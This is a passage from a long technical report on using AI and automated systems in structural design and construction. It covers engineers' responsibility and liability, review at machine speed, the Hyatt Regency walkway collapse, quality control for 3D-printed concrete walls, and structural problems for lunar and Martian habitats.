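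State rules give more detail. Training material from North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), lists what the state's engineering board requires. The engineer must

- know the scope, needs and limits of the work,
- have the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, and use that authority throughout,
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and
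- keep the calculations and other records.

If anyone disputes it, the engineer has to show that these conditions were met.

The rules also restrict whose work an engineer may seal. Until May 2024, a North Carolina engineer could have responsible charge only over an employee, according to NC Construction News' *Law*. The New Mexico Administrative Code allows engineers to seal documents they did not personally prepare, under certain conditions. Utah's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, covers work partly prepared by another licensed professional and requires a thorough review of the part the sealing engineer is responsible for. These provisions are written as if a person drew the plans. An AI system has no licence or employer, so the safest reading is that it is a tool and that the engineer using it must control the work as closely as if they had prepared it alone.

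That is hard to do with a system that makes its choices in seconds. An engineer who seals a PE-Loop design should be able to explain why it has a second core. It may have one because a language model picked that change from a list after the design failed a stiffness limit. Records like those Qin and colleagues keep would let the engineer find this out, but the engineer would still have to judge whether a second core was a sensible remedy.

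### What engineering bodies have said about AI

In July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy stating that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer (ASCE, 2024). An article on its website warned that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence (ASCE, 2025). American licensing boards held workshops on the subject in August 2025 (NCEES, *Minutes and Reference Material*, 2025). NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced an ethics case on the use of AI in engineering.

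PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, gives more guidance on daily practice. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports responsible and transparent use and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses. NCSEA, the American federation of structural engineers' associations, offers firms a sample policy. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on professional liability. A summary in the trade magazine HPAC Engineering, *ACEC Research* (2026), reports that engineers stay responsible for the quality of their work whatever AI they use. Singapore's building authority takes a similar approach in CORENET X, where the qualified persons who lead a submission keep their existing duties.

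These statements establish who is responsible for a design, but not how much checking is enough. *Transforming Structural Engineering* (Dane and Naser, 2025) proposes that the profession write a standard for AI-driven designs, modelled on those for performance-based design, to set a minimum level of care. The NSPE position statement on AI asks that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct effect on public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If lawmakers adopted this, the developers of a widely used design system would share a duty that now falls on thousands of users. NSPE is still working out what licensed engineers' obligations should be when they use AI agents. Its *AI and the Licensed Engineer* describes a workgroup that is collecting views on this from firms, insurers and lawyers.

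### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act. These include the law on lifts but not the one on construction products. A system can also be high-risk because it serves a use on a separate list, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

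Designing a building or a bridge is on neither list. On a plain reading, software that sizes the beams of an office block is not high-risk, while AI that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open may be. The European Commission can add uses to the second list, but only within the areas it already covers, and structural design is not one of them. Companies that supply general-purpose language models have separate duties under the Act, such as documentation, but these do not require anyone to check a structural design. Safety in structural design therefore still depends mainly on national building law and the engineers designated under it.

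### Who is liable

*Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026) compares two engineers in the United States who use machine learning to produce identical steel connections. One checks the results by hand calculation or against safe upper and lower bounds, explains every change, and keeps a file that would let another engineer repeat the design without the software. The other copies the results from a vendor's website, checks a few at random, and cites the vendor's claim of 95% reliability.

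If the first design fails, a court would ask whether the engineer showed the care of a competent professional, and the engineer's insurance would normally cover the claim. The second file looks more like the record of a purchased product, so an injured person could argue for strict liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The vendor could become a co-defendant, and the engineer could be accused of "plan stamping", or sealing work without controlling it.

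Naser also argues that engineers should tell owners and officials about the software and its limits whenever that information might change a reasonable person's decision. An owner who knew that a model was less reliable for unusual loads might ask an engineer before turning an office into a store room. These cases are hypothetical, and courts may see them differently. The cases also depend heavily on documents. Because the connections are identical, the better file improves the engineer's legal position but doesn't make the building stronger unless the checking behind it finds an error.

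European law is moving towards strict liability for software. A revised directive on product liability covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It does not count information as a product, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a faulty drawing is part of the software or information that the software produced. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

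Time is a greater obstacle to claims over latent errors. Under the directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, and English law gives people 15 years to sue over new homes that are unfit to live in. Champlain Towers South stood for forty years before it collapsed. A design company may have closed by then, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the slowest failures. Compulsory insurance that stays with the building would help.

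### Signatures at machine speed

With its fastest language model, PE-Loop typically took 1.6 minutes per building. At that rate, one copy could produce 300 designs in an eight-hour day, and an engineer working the same hours would have 96 seconds to review and sign each one. Nobody can follow the loads through a building or recalculate a joint in that time, so the signature would show only that the engineer trusts the software. It might also do harm, because officials and builders may check a sealed design less carefully. Under the standard of NSPE and the North Carolina board, the engineer would not have responsible charge.

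Defenders of fast approval can reply that engineers have never checked every number. They rely on tested software, recalculate a few critical members and look for anything odd. If an engineer recalculates n designs chosen at random, and a fault affects a share p of all designs, then

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the recalculation always reveals it. With 50 designs in the sample:

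| Share of designs with the fault | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

Sampling is good at catching mistakes that an automated designer repeats, which are the most dangerous ones across many buildings. When a sample reveals such a mistake, the firm should stop every design from that version of the software, including those that engineers have already signed. Sampling is unlikely to catch a rare error in one unusual building. The engineer also learns nothing about the designs outside the sample, so sampling alone cannot satisfy a rule that requires responsible charge of each design.

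Independent recalculation covers some of that gap, since a second system can analyse every design from the drawings within minutes. It will still miss errors in formulas that both systems share, and somebody has to check that the second system is sound. The reply therefore succeeds only if the engineer also reviews each building. Before the software starts, the engineer can approve the loads, the hard limits and the main arrangement of the structure. Afterwards, the engineer can trace the loads to the ground, recalculate at least one critical joint, and read the list of changes the system made. This work takes hours instead of seconds, which limits how many designs one person can honestly sign in a week.

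Since so little is known about how well people check designs, a firm should also measure it. It can add designs with deliberate errors to the review queue, list them in a register that reviewers cannot see, and count how many the reviewers reject. An engineer who signs most of these designs is not providing a check, even if the file records a review.

### A combined rule for acceptance

These findings suggest giving every check the power to stop a design, but only the engineer the power to release it:

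- The physics engine rejects any design with a negative margin, a failed calculation or missing data.
- A separate analysis rejects any design whose main forces differ from the first by more than the agreed amount.
- A language-model reviewer may raise objections but cannot accept anything. The engineer answers each objection in writing.
- The engineer may reject a design that passes everything else, but cannot release one that breaks a hard limit unless a person with the authority to change the brief has done so.

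A bad design then gets through only if every check misses it, but there are more false alarms. If each of the three automated checks independently stops 5% of sound designs, about 14% of sound designs (1 − 0.95³) will need a second look. The firm has to plan for those hours from the start, because a reviewer who falls behind will be tempted to clear the alarms without reading them.

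## Controlling construction and watching the finished structure

An accepted design can still become an unsafe building if workers or machines use the wrong steel, put steel in the wrong place, or change a detail because it is awkward to build.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the year-old Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people, according to SGH, an engineering firm that investigated it for the construction manager's insurer.

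One walkway hung directly above the other. In the contract drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) explains that the steel fabricator's shop drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The first ran from the roof to the upper walkway, and the second hung the lower walkway from the upper one.

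Two people can hang from one rope if each grips it. If the lower person holds the upper person's ankles instead, the upper person's grip has to support both. The same thing happened to the nuts under the upper walkway:

one rod: load on the upper connection = 90 kN

two rods: 90 + 90 ≈ 180 kN

| Upper connection | One rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
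| Strength expected under the code (1.67 × load) | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average actual strength | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The crowd made little difference, because at the most heavily loaded connection the walkways' own weight, 84 kN, already exceeded the estimated strength of 81 kN. The people added about 11 kN. No connection had enough spare strength to carry a failed neighbour's load, so the failure of any one would have brought down both walkways.

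Marshall and colleagues found no significant fault in the materials or workmanship. The builders made what the shop drawings showed, and the contractor, structural engineer and architect had all stamped those drawings as reviewed. The original detail also failed to meet the building code, although it would have held the load present that night. Days after the engineers issued structural drawings, the project team agreed to a second change, adding gypsum board for fire protection. The board made up about 13% of a typical span's weight, and the investigators could not tell whether anyone had adjusted the structure for it.

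Glenn Bell, who worked on the investigation and now directs the American branch of CROSS, thinks the usual focus on the rods is too narrow. In his account, summarised in International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS-UK highlights collapse risks across a structure's full life*, construction began before the design was complete, two key structural staff left midway, and the review of shop drawings was rushed. Two inspection firms were dismissed and never replaced. Part of the atrium roof fell during construction, yet two independent rechecks of the atrium missed the walkways. The engineer and fabricator later disputed what they had said by telephone about the rods, according to a timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*.

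### A site change reopens the design check

The specification should therefore say that changing a member, joint, material, load or building sequence cancels acceptance of every part whose forces or strength the change could affect, until those parts pass the original checks again.

Software can compare the shop drawings and each robot's instructions with the accepted model and list every difference. A named engineer may record in writing that a difference is harmless. A robot that cannot reach the planned position of a bar should stop and report the problem instead of choosing another position.

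The new check has to cover the strength of the joint as well as the force in it. Recalculating the forces at the Hyatt would have exposed the doubled load but not the weakness of the original connection. Marshall and colleagues note that the connection was not among those suggested in the American steel manual, and that nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength without a validated model or tests.

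England has a version of this rule for homes, hospitals and care homes at least 18 m or seven storeys high. The builder needs the regulator's approval before making a "major" change to the approved plans and must notify the regulator of certain lesser ones. Such a rule can cause delays because a large site produces many changes, and workers may go around a slow process. Automated analysis helps because, if a recalculation takes minutes, an engineer can deal with most small changes the same day.

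### Designers, contractors and the gap between them

Duckenfield (2016), in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, examined 32 cases and blamed contractors for about 60% and designers for about 40%. Designers made the three potentially deadliest errors, which were in a curved bridge, a school staircase and a building on piles in contaminated ground.

The 60% figure is uncertain. Even a random sample of 32 cases would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 77%, and this sample was not random. Duckenfield drew the cases from personal experience and interviews with senior structural engineers, then chose those with good technical detail and interesting lessons. Engineers may also remember a contractor's mistakes more readily than their own. The Hyatt case also doesn't fit neatly into a two-way split, because a fabricator proposed the change and an engineer's office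 stamped it.

Design offices send some errors to site. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam by people who sometimes make mistakes. The share of error-free designs rose from 78% with no checking to 85% when designers checked their own work and 89% when a superior checked it too. About one design in nine would still leave the office with an error. The error rates are partly subjective, and de Haan and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare ways of working. The model also leaves out construction, so it doesn't estimate how many errors builders would catch or add. Site workers who see something odd need a way to question even an accepted design.

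### What construction machines do

Single-task robots on building sites in 2025 and 2026 cover several stages of the work. Excavators and bulldozers with satellite positioning, cameras and laser scanners can dig or level ground to a digital plan, and some can work without a driver in the cab. Other machines drive piles for solar farms. Layout robots print the floor plan on a bare slab to show where walls and pipes go. TyBot, an American machine that travels over a bridge deck on a gantry, ties reinforcing bars where they cross. Printers build walls from layers of concrete.

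Each machine can injure someone today or leave a fault that injures someone years later. The two dangers need separate limits.

| Machine | Danger to people nearby | Possible latent error | Check on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator | Striking or burying a worker | Correct depth, but soft soil under the foundation | Engineer tests the soil before anyone pours concrete |
| Layout robot | Low, mostly tripping | A misplaced line that every later trade follows | Surveyor measures from separate reference points |
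| Bar-tying robot | Crushing or trapping | Neat ties on too few bars | Inspector counts and measures the bars |
| Wall printer | Moving arm or gantry, wet cement | Weak bond between layers | Strength tests and a log of every delay |

If the drawing calls for four reinforcing bars and only two are in place, a bar-tying robot would tie those two just as neatly, so its report of completed ties is no evidence that the steel matches the drawing.

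Standards also treat the two dangers separately. ISO's *Additive manufacturing for construction* (2023) covers the quality of the printing process but excludes the health and safety aspects of operating robotic equipment. Sometimes a measure that protects people can weaken the structure. For example, a printer should stop if a worker steps too close, but stopping delays the next layer. Every emergency stop should therefore trigger a check of the wall as well as of people's safety.

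### Why time and weather matter in a printed wall

A concrete printer pushes a strip of fresh mix, called a bead, through a nozzle and lays the next bead on top. No mould holds the wall in shape, so the mix has to be soft enough to pump and stiff enough to support the layers above. The joint between two layers is often the weakest place. If the lower layer dries or sets too far before the printer adds the next one, the two bond poorly and form a "cold joint".

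Wolfs, Bos and Salet (2019), in *The Influence of Process Parameters on Inter-Layer Adhesion*, studied how nozzle height, surface drying and the delay between layers affect the bond between them. Results have varied widely between laboratories. Bos, Menna and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical properties of 3D printed concrete*, cite earlier studies in which changing the direction of the load relative to the layers cut bending strength by about 10% to 67%.

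Thirty laboratories tested about 5,000 samples of 3D-printed concrete under a common plan. Mechtcherine (2025), in *Mechanical properties of 3D printed concrete*, describes how they also made some samples with a deliberate cold joint and cured others differently. On average, printed concrete was weaker and less stiff in compression than the same material cast in a mould. In bending, it was stronger than cast concrete in two orientations and weaker in the third. A companion paper, also called *Mechanical properties of 3D printed concrete* (2025), reports that strength can fall significantly when the main pull acts across the joint between layers, as it does when wind bends a wall.

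The differences between laboratories were large and sometimes inconsistent, so a designer cannot safely rely on a bond strength measured on someone else's printer. Bos and colleagues therefore recommend testing each combination of material and printing equipment.

The design of the building affects the delay too. If one layer of a house has 60 m of wall and the nozzle moves at 150 mm per second,

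delay between layers = 60 / 0.15 = 400 seconds, or 6 minutes 40 seconds

Suppose the longest delay between layers the builder has tested is 10 minutes. A five-minute stop to clear a blocked hose, added to the normal delay, would exceed that. So would a larger house with 100 m of wall per layer, where the normal delay is about 11 minutes, even with the same mix and printer. The automated designer therefore needs the longest tested delay as a hard limit on the layout.

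### Standards for printed walls

The first American route to approval was AC509, a set of acceptance criteria from ICC Evaluation Service, part of the International Code Council. Building codes had no rules for printed walls, so the criteria rely on a clause that lets officials consider research reports on unusual materials, as the International Code Council explains. A manufacturer has its product tested against AC509 and receives a report to show to officials. Black Buffalo 3D received the first such report, according to the magazine gb&d. The edition on sale, the International Code Council's *AC509 3D Automated Construction Technology For 3D Concrete Walls*, dates from August 2023.

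ICC 1150 turns this approach into a general standard, which has legal force only where a state, city or other government adopts it. It became an approved American National Standard on 15 July 2026, according to the International Code Council's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026). It covers walls in single- and multi-storey buildings, but its seismic design rules cover only the two lowest American categories of earthquake risk, A and B, according to the shop page for the International Code Council's *ICC 1150-2026 Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (2026).

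ISO/ASTM 52939, an international standard in force since December 2023, does not cover robot safety. It also excludes design approval and the testing of material properties, so compliance does not show that a wall is strong enough.

The third draft of ICC 1150, the International Code Council's *Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (2025), has the builder print two trial pieces of 17 layers each before construction, with the same mix and equipment as the real walls. At two of the joints between layers, the builder waits for the longest delay it intends to allow. At another, it stops for at least eight hours and then follows its own restart procedure. A laboratory then cuts up the pieces and tests them in compression, in bending and by pulling the layers apart. The published edition may differ from this draft.

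The builder repeats these trials every year, after any substantive change to the mix or equipment, and whenever site conditions differ from those of the trial by more than 20°F (11°C) or 20% humidity. During construction, an inspector visits when printing starts and at least once a day, and the builder logs each batch, layer time and weather reading.

The draft also treats excess concrete cautiously. Its weight counts when it adds to the load, but concrete outside the contact area between layers does not count when weight helps hold the wall down. The designers of the Florida footbridge did the opposite when they increased a helpful weight in their calculations.

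The draft's routine tests during construction measure how the fresh mix flows, its air content and its compressive strength, but not the bond between layers, which is the property a delay is most likely to damage. The draft tests that bond directly only in the trial pieces. A project specification can close this gap by requiring pull-off tests on a sample wall printed on site each week, including one joint made after a delay as long as the longest that week.

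### Hold points for one printed wall

A hold point is a stage at which work must stop until a named check has passed. The plan below is for a load-bearing wall 3 m high, with hollow vertical cores that workers fill with steel bars and grout. *Building Codes and Regulation May Determine the Future Growth*, an article on the trade website Fabbaloo, lists several other ways to reinforce printed walls, including mesh, fibres and post-tensioning, and each would need its own plan. The limits for weather and crushing strength follow the draft of ICC 1150. Limits marked with an asterisk are examples, and the project engineer would have to set the actual values.

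| Stage | Measurement | Limit | Who releases the next step | After a failed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | Weather station reads temperature and humidity; inspector checks mix, printer and nozzle | Within 20°F and 20% humidity of the trial; same mix and equipment | Inspector | Wait, or repeat the trial |
| Bars rising from the foundation | Surveyor measures each bar | All present, within 10 mm* | Engineer | Engineer designs a repair; nobody bends bars into place |
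| Each layer | Printer clock records the delay; laser scanner measures the bead | Delay no longer than in the trial; width within 5 mm* | Control program, while both readings pass | Printer stops; inspector orders the tested restart procedure or removal of the layer |
| Steel in the cores | Inspector lowers a camera into every core | All bars present, correct size and grade, within 10 mm* | Inspector, and the engineer for critical walls | Correct and inspect again; grout pump stays locked |
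| Filling the cores | Flow meter records the volume of grout | At least 98% of the calculated volume* | Inspector | Find the void and fill it |
| Before the wall carries the roof | Laboratory crushes samples | Average of any three tests in a row meets the specified strength; none falls more than 500 psi below it (for specified strengths up to 5,000 psi) | Engineer | Keep the roof off, test pieces cut from the wall, then recalculate, strengthen or demolish |

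The limit must allow for error in the instrument. If the design can tolerate a bar 10 mm out of place and the survey is accurate to 3 mm, the inspector should accept readings only up to 7 mm. The limit also has to match the building errors that the engineer assumed in the strength checks, because a design checked with steel 10 mm too low may not be strong enough with steel 20 mm too low.

A machine's own measurements should not be the only check on its work. If a printer's positioning system is 30 mm off, the printer will put the wall in the wrong place and record it as correct. The surveyor therefore needs reference points separate from the printer's. For the same reason, the robot's control program should be unable to unlock the grout pump. The inspector's signed release unlocks it, and the record keeps failed readings as well as passes.

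Inspection has to come before the work is covered. A missing reinforcing bar in an open core can be fixed in a few minutes. Once the core is grouted, an inspector has to break into the wall or rely on radar or a magnetic cover meter, which can be unreliable where bars are closely spaced. People also find it harder to reject work that would then have to be demolished. The order matters more with machines, which can cover a mistake within minutes and repeat it in the next wall. After the grout is poured, a low flow meter reading is one of the few warnings left. In a core 3 m high, a 5% shortfall could leave 150 mm without grout.

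Some samples for the final strength test cannot be tested until they are 28 days old. The builder can use seven-day results to decide whether printing may continue, but should not add the roof until tests show that the wall is strong enough to carry it.

Inspectors can do some of their work remotely. Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) reports growing use of smart glasses and live video to supervise several sites at once. It also announced in *Next Phase of Research and Innovation Funding Initiatives, Refreshed Green Mark* (2026) that structural projects above S$75 million must appoint licensed supervision firms from 2028. Remote inspectors should be able to choose where the camera points, because otherwise the contractor decides what they see.

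Some structures should also be load tested before they open. Of 42 iron bridge collapses between 1852 and 1893 that Duckenfield cites from an early survey, nine happened during load tests. A test to the full design load would have broken the Hyatt connections, regardless of what the drawings showed. Nobody must be on or under the structure during a test, and a test cannot reproduce the effects of an earthquake or decades of corrosion.

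### Records that last as long as the building

After the Grenfell Tower fire, the UK government introduced the "golden thread", a digital record of a building's design, construction and later changes. Higher-risk buildings in England must have this record, and the people responsible for an occupied residential tower must keep it accurate and up to date.

The record for a building that machines designed or built should include the design files, software versions, printer logs, photographs of the steel before workers covered it, and a survey of the finished structure. Where a finished wall differs from the drawing, the record should show the wall as built, so that an engineer who later calculates its strength does not rely on the drawing. Using an open file format and keeping an independent copy would make the record more likely to survive a change of software or the failure of a company.

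### What inspection and sensors can detect

Periodic inspection is good at finding visible decay such as cracks, rust stains and rot. Inspection rules often follow a disaster. After a balcony collapse killed six people in Berkeley, California, in 2015, the city ordered an inspection of existing balconies, decks and outside stairs within six months and then every three years, according to Duckenfield. Florida now requires structural inspections of condominium buildings of three or more storeys, usually at 30 years and every ten years after that. An inspector who has the original record can go straight to the joints whose failure would bring down others.

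Sensors can monitor a structure between inspections. Tilt meters and satellite radar can detect slow settlement, strain gauges measure stretching at chosen points, and accelerometers record how a building vibrates. If the building's mass stays the same, its natural frequency varies with the square root of its stiffness, so a 10% loss of stiffness throughout the structure lowers the frequency by about 5%. But changes in temperature can shift the frequency by a similar amount, and damage to one joint may hardly affect it.

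The Hyatt's third-floor walkway, which hung separately and did not fall, shows the limit of this method. Its main sideways vibration measured about 3.75 cycles per second, close to the 3.76 that Marshall and colleagues calculated, yet its connections had only about 53% of the strength expected under the code. The vibration measurement showed how stiff the walkway was but not how much more load it could take. Checking for sag would not have helped much either, because the walkways that fell had dropped by at most about half an inch under their own weight, and the investigators doubted that anyone would have worried about it.

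Brittle failures are the hardest to catch because the structure may barely move before it breaks. Some show warning signs, such as the sagging deck at Champlain Towers South, but these help only if a sensor is close to the right joint and somebody acts on the reading. Monitoring should therefore never be a reason to accept a weaker or more brittle design.

False alarms limit how useful monitoring is across many buildings. Suppose sensors monitor 10,000 buildings, one of which starts to fail each year. If the sensors catch 90% of real failures and raise a false alarm in 1% of sound buildings each year, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. The plan needs engineers who can investigate quickly and a named person with the authority to evacuate the building during the investigation.

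### Recalling every building with the same error

When someone finds a design error in one building, the owners of every other building with the same error need to know. Finding those buildings can be slow without records. In August 2023 the UK government told more than 100 English schools to close buildings or rooms containing RAAC, a lightweight concrete that can fail suddenly. Officials had spent over a year sending questionnaires to find out which schools had it.

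A design system that stores its models can search much faster for buildings affected by an error. Suppose it has designed 10,000 buildings and its punching check turns out to be wrong for slabs that carry planters. The developer corrects the check and reruns it on every building. At three minutes per building, 50 computers would finish in ten hours. The rerun should use the as-built models and include buildings designed with every version of the software, because the error may predate the version in which someone noticed it.

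Engineers can then rank the affected buildings by how far they fall short and how many people are at risk. Owners of the worst ones may have to close an area, remove the planters or install props the same day, before anyone designs a permanent repair. The recall stays open until an engineer has inspected or strengthened each building on the list.

Car makers in many countries must by law recall dangerous vehicles, and they can trace the owners through registration records. Building designs generally have no equivalent. A public authority, not the developer, should keep a register of which autonomous system designed each building.

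## Building where no code exists: the Moon and Mars

On Earth, an engineer can look up the strength of concrete, the design wind for a town and the chance of failure that society accepts. No building codes, standards or construction experience exist for the Moon, Mars or any other body beyond Earth, as Dyke, Sharma and colleagues note in *Establishing Standards for Lunar ISRU Structural Materials*. (ISRU, in-situ resource utilisation, means using what is already there.) An automated designer would have no code clauses to translate, so the people who write its brief must supply the numbers themselves or admit that they don't have them.

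### Unknown materials, hazards and risk

The local building material is regolith. Builders could bind it with cement, sulphur or a polymer, or sinter it (heat it until the grains fuse). Dyke and colleagues expect the result to behave like unreinforced concrete, brittle and much weaker in tension than in compression. They list many open questions, including whether it hardens properly in a vacuum, whether it stretches slowly under load, and how repeated heating, radiation, spilled fuel and oxygen affect it. Most tests so far have used small samples of imitation regolith made on Earth, and sample sizes and test methods vary between laboratories.

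Engineers also need to know how much the strength varies. Concrete made on site typically has a standard deviation of 15% of its average strength, so designers assume a strength of only about 75 to 80% of the average. Nobody has measured this variation in lunar material, which may also differ between sites.

There are also few measurements of the hazards. The temperature of the lunar surface can change by about 250°C between day and night. Moonquakes occasionally reach magnitude 5 and can last an hour, but engineers have little data on shaking at any particular site. The Moon also has no atmosphere to slow meteoroids before they hit.

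There is no agreed level of risk either. Dyke and colleagues note that target failure rates on Earth run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million per year, depending on the structure. They think the public would accept fewer deaths on the Moon, given the reaction to the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The JCSS targets described earlier imply the opposite, because they allow more risk where extra strength is very expensive. A design program cannot settle this disagreement, so the agency responsible for the mission has to choose a target failure rate before design starts, and the crew should know what it is.

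Some failure modes may not be on anyone's list. *A new launch pad failure mode* (2024) examines the concrete pad that broke up under the first Starship orbital test flight. It concludes that exhaust gas built up beneath the surface until the concrete failed in tension and burst upwards, much as gas breaks the rock cap of a volcano. The thin, cheap pads proposed for the Moon may be more prone to this failure, and flying debris could hit the spacecraft or the base.

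### Calls for a lunar code, and where NASA's standards stop

In June 2026 Nerma Caluk, a lunar specialist at the architecture and engineering firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, called for a lunar building code with design criteria specific to the Moon. Caluk was speaking at a space resources meeting in Colorado, reported in *Do we need a lunar building code to build moon bases safely?*

Work on parts of such a code has begun. The American Concrete Institute announced a committee on lunar concrete in 2023. In *Robotic Infrastructure Construction and Maintenance Systems*, Ritter, Bokhari and colleagues (2026) expect their work on robot-assembled structures to become a basis for robotic construction standards. The standards NASA asks for in its *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) cover connections between different suppliers' systems, such as power, docking and communications. Together, these efforts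 do not yet provide a code that a designer could follow.

NASA has structural standards for spacecraft. NASA-STD-5001 sets factors of safety and strength tests for flight hardware, NASA-STD-5019 deals with cracks, and NASA-STD-6016 with materials and manufacturing. NASA-STD-3001 covers crew health and living conditions. All four are relevant to a module that a factory builds on Earth and a rocket delivers to the Moon.

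They help much less with a wall made from local regolith, because the structural standards depend on materials with well-documented strength. For critical parts, aerospace engineers often use a strength that they are 95% confident at least 99% of the material exceeds. If they assume nothing about how strength is distributed, they need 299 specimens before they can use the weakest result as that value, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A new site or a new sintering process might require another 299. The health standard specifies the air the crew needs, but it doesn't help the designer determine whether a regolith wall will hold that air in.

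### Holding the air in

Gravity keeps most masonry and concrete on Earth in compression. A habitat full of breathable air in a vacuum is more like a gas cylinder, with walls in tension. For a cylinder of 4 m radius at 100 kPa, roughly normal air pressure on Earth:

hoop tension = pressure × radius = 100 × 4 = 400 kN per metre of length

stress in a wall 0.5 m thick = 400 / 0.5 = 800 kPa = 0.8 MPa

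Each metre of wall must resist a pull equal to the weight of about 40 tonnes on Earth. The air also pushes on each end of the cylinder with about 5,000 kN.

Ordinary concrete can resist perhaps 3 MPa in tension, well above the general stress of 0.8 MPa. Openings remove much of this margin, because the stress around a small round hole in a pressurized cylinder reaches about 2.5 times the general value, or 2 MPa in this case.

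Size uses up more. A brittle object fails at its worst flaw, and a large wall has more flaws than a small sample. The simplest theory gives

wall strength / sample strength = (sample volume / wall volume)^(1/m)

where m describes how consistent the material is. If m is 10 and the wall has a million times the volume of the sample, the wall has only a quarter of the sample's strength. A material that tested at 3 MPa in the laboratory would then fail at 0.75 MPa, and the habitat would burst before it reached working pressure. The value of m is an assumption, and this formula can exaggerate the effect in concrete-like materials. Dyke and colleagues give the same warning in general terms: very small specimens are likely to make the material look stronger than it is.

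Piling regolith on top does not solve the problem, because lunar gravity is weak. At a density of 1,700 kg/m³, the depth whose weight would balance the air pressure is

100,000 / (1,700 × 1.62) ≈ 36 m

Radiation shielding is much thinner. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* that limiting the cosmic-ray dose on Mars to 10 millisieverts a year takes about 63,000 tonnes of cover per hectare, or 6.3 tonnes per square metre. At the same density, that cover would be about 3.7 m thick.

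| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1.62 m/s² | 3.71 m/s² |
| Regolith needed to balance 100 kPa inside | about 36 m | about 16 m |
| Pressure from 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre | about 10 kPa | about 23 kPa |
| Time for a radio signal to reach Earth | about 1.3 seconds | about 3 to 22 minutes |

The cover offsets only a tenth of the habitat's internal air pressure on the Moon and a quarter on Mars. It also adds an opposite load, because the shell must hold up the cover without air pressure before the habitat is pressurised or after a leak. The brief should require the shell to withstand full internal pressure without the cover, and the cover's full weight without internal pressure. Counting on the cover to hold the shell together would repeat the error of the Florida footbridge's designers, who overestimated a weight that worked in the structure's favour.

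Lowering the air pressure would reduce the tension in proportion, but the air would then need a higher share of oxygen, which makes materials burn more easily. The specification has to fix the pressure, because otherwise an optimiser could lower it to allow thinner walls and so increase the risk of fire.

The specification also has to state how quickly the crew can deal with a leak. Turyshev requires the time to detect, isolate and repair a failure to be shorter than the time until the reserve runs out. Air would escape at the speed of sound through a crack 1 m long and 1 mm wide. In a habitat 10 m long with a volume of about 500 m³, the pressure would fall from 100 to 70 kPa, about the level at 3,000 m on Earth, in roughly 15 minutes. If closing the doors to the damaged section takes 20 minutes, the design fails this condition.

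### Heat, cold and restraint

A material that cannot shrink as it cools goes into tension. If something restrains it completely in two directions, the stress is

stress = E × α × ΔT / (1 − ν)

where E is the stiffness, α is the expansion per degree, ΔT is the temperature change and ν, Poisson's ratio, measures how much the material narrows when stretched. Plausible round numbers for a rock-like material are E = 20,000 MPa, α = 6 millionths per degree and ν = 0.2. Cooling by 250°C then gives

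20,000 × 0.000006 × 250 / 0.8 ≈ 38 MPa

The calculated tension of about 38 MPa is more than twelve times the material's assumed tensile strength of 3 MPa. The calculation also assumes that the material stays elastic, that its properties don't change with temperature, and that it was free of stress at its hottest. If it was free of stress halfway through the temperature range, the tension halves to 19 MPa, still far above the assumed strength. With these figures, cooling by only 20°C would crack it.

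Real structures are rarely so tightly restrained, and a designer can use that. Mount, Hollister and colleagues (2025), in *Lunar Landing and Launching Pad Design Considerations Using ISRU Materials*, design a sintered pad for spacecraft of up to 50 tons as a plain slab resting on prepared ground. If the slab can slide, only friction restrains it:

stress = friction coefficient × density × gravity × length / 2

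On the Moon, ground friction produces a stress of about 0.06 MPa in a slab 20 m long with a density of 2,500 kg/m³ and a friction coefficient of 1.5. This is roughly 1/600 of the stress under full restraint. An automated designer that joined the slab rigidly to a foundation to make it stiffer would lose this advantage.

Sliding does not help when the top of the slab is much hotter or colder than the bottom. The slab then tends to curl, and if its weight or a parked spacecraft keeps it flat, half the difference in strain becomes stress. With the same material values, a 40°C difference produces 3 MPa. A few metres of regolith cover protect a habitat from most of the monthly temperature swing, but a landing pad must stay exposed, and rocket exhaust heats it suddenly.

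Mount and colleagues apply a single overall factor of safety instead of partial factors, because nobody has the data to calibrate the latter. They aim to keep the slab free of cracks in normal use and warn that their numbers may change once engineers understand the material better.

### A specification that records its own gaps

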